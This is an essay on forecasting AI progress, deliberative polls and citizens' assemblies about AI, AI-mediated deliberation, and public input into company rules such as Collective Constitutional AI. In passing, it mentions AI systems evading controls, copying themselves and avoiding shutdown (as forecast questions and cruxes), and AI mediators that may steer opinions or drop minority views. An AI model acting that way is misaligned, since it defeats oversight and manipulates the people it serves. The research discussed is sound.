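Everyone on the panel answers the same questions. Participants give a probability for a yes-or-no event and usually a median and a range for a quantity, and they can explain their reasoning in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can see who changed their minds and, eventually, whose forecasts were accurate.

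Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists had similar views on average, but individuals within each profession differed widely. Murphy and colleagues calculate that disagreement between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49 per cent. Someone's profession is therefore a poor guide to what they expect from AI, and two eminent economists may give a minister quite different forecasts.

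In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. Participants used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture is a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers from 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

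Some participants changed their estimates by more than these small averages suggest. Fifteen per cent raised theirs by more than a point, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a point. Some of this was probably noise, since people do not give exactly the same answer to a difficult question nine months apart.

If a forecaster expects new evidence to raise her estimate, she should raise it already. A well-calibrated group should therefore revise its estimates up about as often as down over the long run. One upward shift is weak evidence of a problem, because a single run of surprising news can move everyone at once. Several more upward shifts would suggest that the panel was habitually too cautious.

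### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4 per cent among the experts and 20.5 per cent among the superforecasters. The experts' median for 2040 was 60 per cent, but a quarter of them gave less than 30 per cent and another quarter gave more than 81 per cent.

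On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in Understanding AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

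The forecast has not been officially resolved yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a qualifying publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably could not have been made without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute notes, in its interview with Mayland, that the solution to the only Millennium Prize Problem solved before the panel's forecasts was recognized seven years after publication. A similar delay would push recognition of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis past the 2030 deadline.

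Scoring forecasts by when the Clay Institute recognises the proof could reward the wrong people. If recognition comes by the deadline, a forecast of 20 per cent will get a Brier score of about 0.64 and Mayland's 40 per cent will get 0.36, where lower is better. If it comes in 2031, after the deadline, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.16. Mayland would then have the worse score, even though he was right to expect more of AI.

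The same rules make the panel's 20 per cent hard to interpret, because some experts may have expected a proof but doubted that the required paperwork would follow. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. By mid-2026 its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5 per cent chance of this happening before 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count for this question either, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

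The errors in other forecasts of mathematical progress are harder to explain away. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on it by the end of 2030, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd also reports a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize calibre, which was almost three decades too late.

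### Forecasting a moving measure

The panel's forecasts of programming were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this section of the test had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but four extra problems are too few to estimate reliably by how much.

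The best-known measure of AI's programming ability is METR's *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers measure how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimate the length of task at which an AI system would succeed at a given rate. An 80 per cent horizon of three hours means that the system should succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person three hours, however long the system itself takes.

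When the panel forecast this measure in spring 2026, the highest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that the experts had forecast for December had already happened.

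Estimates for later models vary widely. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year and in October thought this was on track. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from a broader index of AI capabilities and gets 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September, more than four times Todd's figure. Either estimate would mean that progress had been much faster than the panel's median forecasts.

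Even the measured values are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could as much as double the 80 per cent horizon of recent models, which would raise the May figure to more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure in May could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. The rate of growth was much more stable, with doubling times changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The panel was asked for a number of hours, but the data better support the conclusion that the horizon is rising quickly.

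Equal multiples in time horizon do not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend without knowing this could have made an accurate forecast while wrongly assuming that the two steps were equally hard.

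METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks that a computer can mark but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

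Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. His extrapolated 26.7 hours is 133 times the figure he gets from data on OpenAI's internal use of AI, and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies 80 per cent horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough, because real research tasks depend on context that METR's self-contained tasks leave out, and some of the real tasks may be impossible for anyone. But it is a reason not to treat the panel's low forecasts of test scores as proof that it also underestimated AI's practical effects.

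### Forecasters who came closer

Not all forecasts were far too low. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

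| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
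| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, and one was too high. The respondents did worse at predicting events outside the tests. They expected about half the revenue the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. OpenAI decides those ratings itself, though, so the respondents had to predict a company's decision as well as its models' abilities. A similar question about persuasion could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

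The newsletter readers' success shows that people who already thought AI was moving quickly could predict test scores a year ahead without exaggerating them much. It does not show that they are better forecasters than superforecasters, because they had an easier job. Participants in the 2022 tournament had to look almost three years ahead, and some of the newsletter readers answered after OpenAI had announced a model that scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2 per cent.

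Like the tournament, the survey does not help in choosing between long-run views. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected this later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Todd's comparison, from October 2026, covers more kinds of forecaster. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In his view, anyone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters underestimated revenue as well as benchmark progress. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

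The cautious forecasters have been right so far about the wider economy. Todd acknowledges that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output, and that he and most others expected none by now.

His ranking places people with certified records of accuracy below people with a commercial interest in optimism, which is awkward for anyone who wants authority to depend on such records. Mayland's forecast, for example, was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Hassabis was roughly right about the date, though not about the company. Mayland did better than most of the panel because he gave weight to an interested party whom others had ignored or discounted.

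### How the scoring can mislead

Todd's evidence about company leaders is weaker than his evidence about the panel. Panel members answered fixed questions with dates and rules, whereas leaders choose what to predict and often word it loosely. This makes it easy to select only their successes or only their failures. Their boldest claims are also unresolved. Murphy and colleagues found that leaders of the top companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still ahead.

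Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, including his own. He openly admits mistakes, including giving a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. He judges that three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated range and that the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to measure anyone's calibration, especially when most depend on how quickly the same models improve.

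An early tally of errors is also biased towards finding underestimates of AI progress. A forecast that AI will score 75 per cent by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it cannot prove too high until 2030. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. If two of the low ones have been exceeded by 2026, a count that year would find two underestimates and no overestimates, and a reader may conclude that the panel is biased when it isn't. The FrontierMath result and the olympiad gold medal are both underestimates that could be detected early. If AI had taken until 2035 to win the medal, that error would not have appeared in an early tally.

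The bias does not fully explain the tournament's results. Without the olympiad question, the average probabilities for the AI outcomes rise only to 12 per cent for superforecasters and 30 per cent for experts. The climate questions also show that the scoring could reveal excessive optimism. But the fairest test of the monthly panel will be questions that resolve on a fixed date, whatever the outcome.

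Hindsight also affects which errors people notice. After November 2026, a 20 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem looks too low, but in August 2025 AI had only just reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest for schoolchildren. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) guards against this by writing down a range beforehand. In January 2026 Cotra, who had come third in the survey of 421 people, forecast that the best 50 per cent time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

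By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was still only half her median, and its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was reasonable for her to revise her forecast based on the speed of the increase, but the original forecast had not yet failed.

### A record for citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies have no comparable record of accuracy. Their members mostly recommend policies, such as licensing powerful models, and Brier scores apply only to forecasts. The nearest evidence is from members of the public in these forecasting studies. They did badly in the tournament comparison, and on the monthly panel they expected a FrontierMath score of just 50 per cent by 2030. But unlike assembly members, they had not spent several weekends questioning witnesses, so their results are weak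 evidence of how accurate an assembly would be.

Organisers could test the accuracy of assembly members' forecasts at modest cost. Before the briefing, and again before the final vote, members could give probabilities for 30 events due within two years, such as whether a developer will report that a model evaded its controls, or whether a named system will pass a particular safety test. People who volunteered for the same assembly but weren't selected in the lottery could answer the same questions without a briefing. Analysts would then compare both groups' forecasts with those of superforecasters and with a simple extrapolation of current trends. The list would need to include dramatic events that probably won't happen. Otherwise, members who came to expect rapid change in everything would seem to be good forecasters if change happened to be rapid. Since many of the answers would depend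 on the same developments, several assemblies would have to repeat the exercise before anyone could be confident in the result.

An assembly could also attach predictions to its recommendations. If members want a law requiring companies to report accidents because they think companies would otherwise conceal them, they could estimate how many unreported accidents will come to light within three years. An accurate forecast would be some evidence that members had understood the facts, and a poor one would undermine that reason for the law.

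## Whether deliberation improves judgement or repeats the briefing

If assembly members did better on a forecasting test after several weekends of evidence, the improvement might come entirely from the briefing, which they could have read at home. Similarly, someone who leaves an assembly more worried about AI may have thought hard about the subject, or may only have heard a persuasive witness.

### What a study has to measure

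To tell whether deliberation improves judgement or repeats the briefing, researchers have to ask participants the same questions before and after the event. They also need a control group that answers both surveys without taking part, because opinions drift with the news and people may reconsider a question just because someone asked it. To separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion, they have to brief some people without having them discuss it, or give different groups different briefings. For questions of fact, they also need an outside standard of correctness, such as whether a predicted event happens.

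A study can still mistake learning facts, changing opinions or reaching agreement for better judgement. If a witness convinces a divided group that a faulty safety test is reliable, the members will have changed their minds and reached agreement, but their judgement will be worse.

People can also change their opinions without agreeing more. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, held a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), the average opinion on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69, but an index of consensus barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.43.

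*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) lists the ways researchers have defined effective deliberation. The list includes the quality of the discussion, changes in knowledge or attitudes, concern for the wider community, and influence on the sponsor's decisions, but not getting the right answer.

### Stanford's polls with Meta

In a *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin in the 1980s, organisers survey a representative sample and give them balanced reading material. The participants talk in small groups and question competing experts, then take the survey again. They do not have to reach agreement. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the opinion changes in such polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence their users. This standard makes sense only if deliberation improved the participants' opinions, which is disputed.

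Meta has run several of these polls with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta develops the reading material with the lab and outside experts, and an AI system moderates the online discussions.

The October 2024 poll was about how AI agents should behave towards their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A control group of 1,033 people only answered the two surveys. The lab recruited each country's sample separately and treats the results as five independent polls.

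A later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives. The last row comes from a forum on AI glasses and other wearables, in which 319 Americans took part.

| Country and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
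| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

These figures cover only participants, so they cannot show how much of each rise would have happened anyway. Opinion also changes considerably between forums. Before a similar forum in 2023, 49.8 per cent of American participants were positive about AI, so the fall over the next two years was larger than the rise during the 2025 forum.

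More specific opinions moved both in favour of AI and against it. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the lab's parent centre at Stanford, participants in the five countries became more likely to agree that AI agents save companies time and help people to be creative. They became less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive, but also less likely to agree that AI will make people feel less lonely. A briefing that simply promoted Meta's products would probably not have produced the last result.

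The sponsor and the researchers emphasised different findings. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as support for "a vision for personalized AI", within limits. CDDRL puts more weight on consent and privacy, and on participants' discomfort with agents that complete tasks without telling the user. Both readings fit the results, since participants liked agents that remember past conversations as long as users stay in control.

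Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results and to support outside researchers studying the data, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The lab was to hold calls with past participants to tell them how Meta had responded. None of these commitments required Meta to adopt a proposal.

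### What participants learned

The American forum on wearables tested knowledge as well as opinion. The share of participants who could pick out the correct description of frontier AI rose from 51 to 79 per cent, and the share who knew what an AI "hallucination" is rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Participants learned much less about how AI works. The share who answered correctly rose from 40 to 47 per cent on how models learn, and from 12 to 13 per cent on the data that language models use.

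The largest gain was on the definition of frontier AI, which the organisers had supplied in the briefing. Knowing the vocabulary helps people follow a debate, but an assembly deciding whether to trust a safety test needs the other kind of knowledge, and these participants gained little of it.

Some apparent changes of opinion came from people who previously had none. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but "don't know" answers and blanks fell from 11 to 2 per cent and the average rating did not change significantly. Other shifts were real changes of mind. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent, and the average rating fell significantly. The same people had become more positive about AI in general, so they had not simply come to favour every proposal.

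### Asking people twice

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants with controls in two earlier Meta forums. The 2022 forum, on the metaverse, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 in four. The organisers had randomly assigned people either to take part or only to answer the surveys.

The controls agreed with each other more the second time, although they had been given nothing to read and had not taken part in any discussion. On a typical question, the variance of their answers fell by 6.8 per cent in 2022 and 5.8 per cent in 2023, compared with 4.0 and 9.3 per cent among participants. The controls therefore converged slightly more than the participants in 2022, and without a control group the organisers of that year's forum could have credited the participants' convergence to deliberation.

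Goyal and colleagues also checked, for each pair of participants, whether the one who had been more supportive of a proposal was still more supportive afterwards. Their figures imply that on a typical question in 2022, the order reversed for about 38 per cent of participant pairs and 35 per cent of control pairs. In 2023 the shares were about 34 and 31 per cent.

They interpret the extra reversals as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of all drifting towards the middle. The difference appeared on more than 90 per cent of questions in both forums, but it is small. Most of the reshuffling happened without any deliberation, presumably because few people give the same number twice on an eleven-point scale. Careless answers at the end of a long event would also produce extra reversals.

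The controls had not seen the briefing, so these comparisons measure the effect of the whole event. A third poll, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges, gives better evidence about the discussion itself. Its 617 participants discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 online groups. Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to rate whether each of 6,232 statements supported the proposal under discussion. A one-point increase in a group's average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a 1.6-point shift in its members' average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10.

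That alone would not prove much, because people already persuaded by the briefing would naturally speak in favour. But the shift was still 1.2 points among members who said nothing on the topic. Since the organisers had assigned people to groups at random, the most likely explanation is that hearing the discussion changed the silent members' views.

So discussion probably does change minds, though not necessarily for good reasons. Statements of support were more strongly linked to opinion when speakers justified them well, and Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to reasons. But the AI model scored justification by whether a speaker gave "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid but unrepresentative story would have scored well.

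### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament tested discussion among people who already knew the subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It had two groups of 11 people, one sceptical about AI risk and the other concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the specialists in the concerned group.

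For eight weeks in 2023, AI-risk sceptics and participants concerned about AI risk read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The sceptics' final estimate of the risk by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's was 20 per cent, more than 160 times as high. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, treats the outcome as evidence of the method's limits.

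The participants did learn more about what divided them. The most important near-term question was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, the answer would resolve little of their disagreement.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, which suggests that the two sides differ less over whether AI could be disastrous than over how soon the world might change that much. Sceptics tended to assume that change would be slow, as it usually has been. However, the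 thousand-year question also counted outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe, which may explain part of the smaller gap.

The remaining disagreement still matters a great deal for policy, because someone who expects the danger to come in 500 years has little reason to support a pause in AI development now.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers other scholars who have worked with their opponents. About 34 per cent of respondents described some change in belief, 24 per cent described none and 41 per cent gave answers classed as complicated. The AI participants were not unusually stubborn by that standard. They had probably understood each other's arguments after so many hours, so more discussion of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

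### Agreement that a machine helps to write

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built to produce agreement. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and returns the top statements. Members rank these and criticise the winner in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

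Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional.

The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. The score did not change when people read each other's opinions without a mediator.

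Participants in these experiments received no briefing and heard from no experts. All they learned about the subject was what other members of their group thought, so their convergence is weak evidence that they were right. Dalkey's students had similarly moved towards the median of their Delphi groups. Tessler and colleagues accept that the machine's statement may be ill-informed if the members' opinions are.

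In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, the groups moved in the same direction on several questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. A political slant in the model might produce this pattern.

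Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards one side were more likely to move to that side, and found no significant link. This is reassuring about crude bias, but the test measured only each statement's position. It could have missed a statement that took a middle position while making one side's reasons sound more attractive.

### Where a mediator can tilt the result

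*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews objections that designing a system to maximise agreement takes for granted that deliberation should aim at agreement. A group that disagrees about a pause in AI development may be better off with a precise account of its disagreement than with a vague statement everyone can sign. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that an AI mediator could write such an account, listing what the group accepts and what it disputes.

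Summaries of large consultations can also leave out minority concerns without readers noticing. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary that omitted those 200 would still cover 98 per cent of the comments. This hypothetical example doesn't show how often such omissions happen, but organisers could measure that by planting a known number of minority comments and counting how many reach the summary.

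An October 2026 experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, comes closer to measuring a mediator's influence. Some participants worked through their views with an AI system before joining a group discussion. Their views shifted by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion, compared with 0.24 points in the control group. During the discussion, their views shifted less than the control group's, by 0.55 points compared with 0.70. The AI system therefore caused some of the change to happen earlier, when no other person was present to object.

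The paper acknowledges that the early shift could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI system. Opinions moved in the same overall direction with and without the system, which makes a consistent political slant less likely. Participants may notice such influence only some of the time. At the American forum on wearables, 20 per cent of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, although over 90 per cent thought it gave everyone a chance to take part.

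### Whether participants return what they were told

The evidence does not support the strongest version of the charge, that participants merely repeat the briefing. If they did, their views should converge, but in the 2022 forum disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on two among the controls. The five countries also responded differently in 2024, when optimism about AI rose by about 12 points in Turkey and by one in South Africa, though part of that difference may be chance because each country had fewer than 200 people. The clearest counterexample is the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, whose views barely changed after many hours of reading and argument.

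A weaker form of the charge, that newcomers largely follow whoever teaches them, is harder to dismiss. Most members of a citizens' assembly on AI would be newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard that had come to hear Soares, who believes advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions.

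Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence also rose the most. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Kestin and Soares regard the rise in confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, but confidence would also have risen if a good speaker had persuaded them of something false. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The study is still a useful warning, because an hour with one advocate moved newcomers much further than two months of debate moved the sceptics.

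A real assembly would hear from several sides, which should reduce the danger, but the organisers choose which sides. For the wearables forum, the advisory committee that vetted the briefing also supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions. If the committee had overlooked an important risk, its experts might well have overlooked it too.

### An experiment that would settle it

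Some studies contain parts of the right design. The project described in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of deliberation or to a group that only received reading materials, although that paper did not use the reading group's data. In 2017 a South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors surveyed people before they received any information, after they studied the materials, and after a three-day session. The three surveys separate the effect of the materials from that of the session, but everyone received the same materials, so the poll cannot show how a different briefing would have affected people's views.

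For AI risk, researchers could recruit 2,400 people and divide them at random into four groups of 600. Two groups would read a briefing by specialists who think the risk is high, and two would read one by informed sceptics. One group in each pair would only read its briefing, while the other would also discuss it in rooms of ten. People who took part in the adversarial collaboration would be good choices to write the briefings.

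Suppose that among those who only read, 60 per cent support a pause after the worried briefing and 40 per cent after the sceptical one. The choice of briefing has made a difference of 20 points. If the difference is still 20 points among those who also talked, discussion has not changed the briefing's effect. If it falls to 5, members have corrected much of the slant, and if it grows to 35, they have amplified it. With groups of this size, and a modest tendency for people in the same room to answer alike, the margin of error on the change would be about ten points. The 2022 Meta forum was more than twice as large, so cost should not rule out a study of this size.

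A fifth group could mix people who had read different briefings. They could tell each other what their briefings had left out, while people in the other rooms could correct a slant only with what they already knew. If the mixed rooms forecast near-term events more accurately than people who had read both briefings without discussing them, discussion would have improved their judgement and not just their information.

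Questions of value have no such standard, but researchers could test whether the answers are stable. After the final survey, everyone who had seen only one briefing would read the other and answer again. If support for a pause ended near 50 per cent whichever briefing people had read first, the result could reasonably be treated as their informed view. If each group stayed close to where its first briefing had left it, the order of the briefings would have determined the result.

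Using AI models in place of citizens would not give reliable results, though it would be cheaper. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this approach on the South Korean poll, building simulated citizens from the records of real respondents. The simulated panel did not reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or the way they changed. Letting the simulated citizens debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

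## What AI companies did with public input

A company that wants to know how the public thinks AI should behave therefore still has to ask people. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so since 2023, and have published enough about it for outsiders to look for evidence that they used the answers. That evidence can be hard to find, because companies revise their rules often, and a change that follows a consultation may have had another cause.

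### The alignment assemblies of 2023

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 because they thought technology was moving faster than democratic institutions could handle, as Andresen (2023) reports in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. They planned their alignment assemblies as a series of pilots because they did not know which method would work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes five from that year:

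| Partner or participants | Question | Purpose of the results |
|---|---|---|
| People from the White House's Summit for Democracy | How will generative AI affect democracy? | Gathering opinions |
| OpenAI | Which risks of language models does the American public want measured and reduced? | Informing model evaluations, release criteria, standards and regulation |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should government policy, and a public "Ideathon", respond to generative AI? | Structuring the Ideathon, then entering policy over the next year |
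| Anthropic | What principles should AI follow? | Training a model |
| Creative Commons | How should it respond when developers train AI on work under its licences? | Guiding the foundation's response |

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Taiwan's promise had a deadline, and Anthropic's was to train a model. But OpenAI could have said that the public's ranking of risks "informed" its release criteria even if it had read the ranking and changed nothing.

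According to Andresen, Siddarth thought it pointless to ask the public to design tests for AI models. Instead, the public would say what worried them, and experts would work out what they could plausibly test. This division of labour is sensible, but it lets the experts drop a worry by calling it untestable. To show that OpenAI used the public's input, an outsider would need to find an evaluation that the company added, or took more seriously, because the public had ranked the relevant risk highly. A statement on SayIt, a transcript archive, describes the assemblies as "pivotal in shaping AI policy" but doesn't name a policy that they changed.

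### How a thousand Americans helped to write a constitution

Anthropic's pilot, Collective Constitutional AI, left the fullest record. It adapted Constitutional AI, the company's method of training a model on written principles. The model produces pairs of answers, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that this method made it possible to steer a model with principles the public had written.

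*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and discloses many of the choices that staff made. The team first chose to consult the American public, partly because several members lived in the United States. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. Staff also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large minority.

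Participants then voted in Polis, an open-source platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own for others to vote on. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Staff wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by the company's existing constitution, and required people to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. They did not discuss the statements with each other.

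Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, and they reworded others so they could keep them. For example, they removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that changing the constitution could not give the model the means to do so. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023. Many AI systems can now send messages and use other software, so whether they should report crimes has become a practical question, and the public's answer would be useful.

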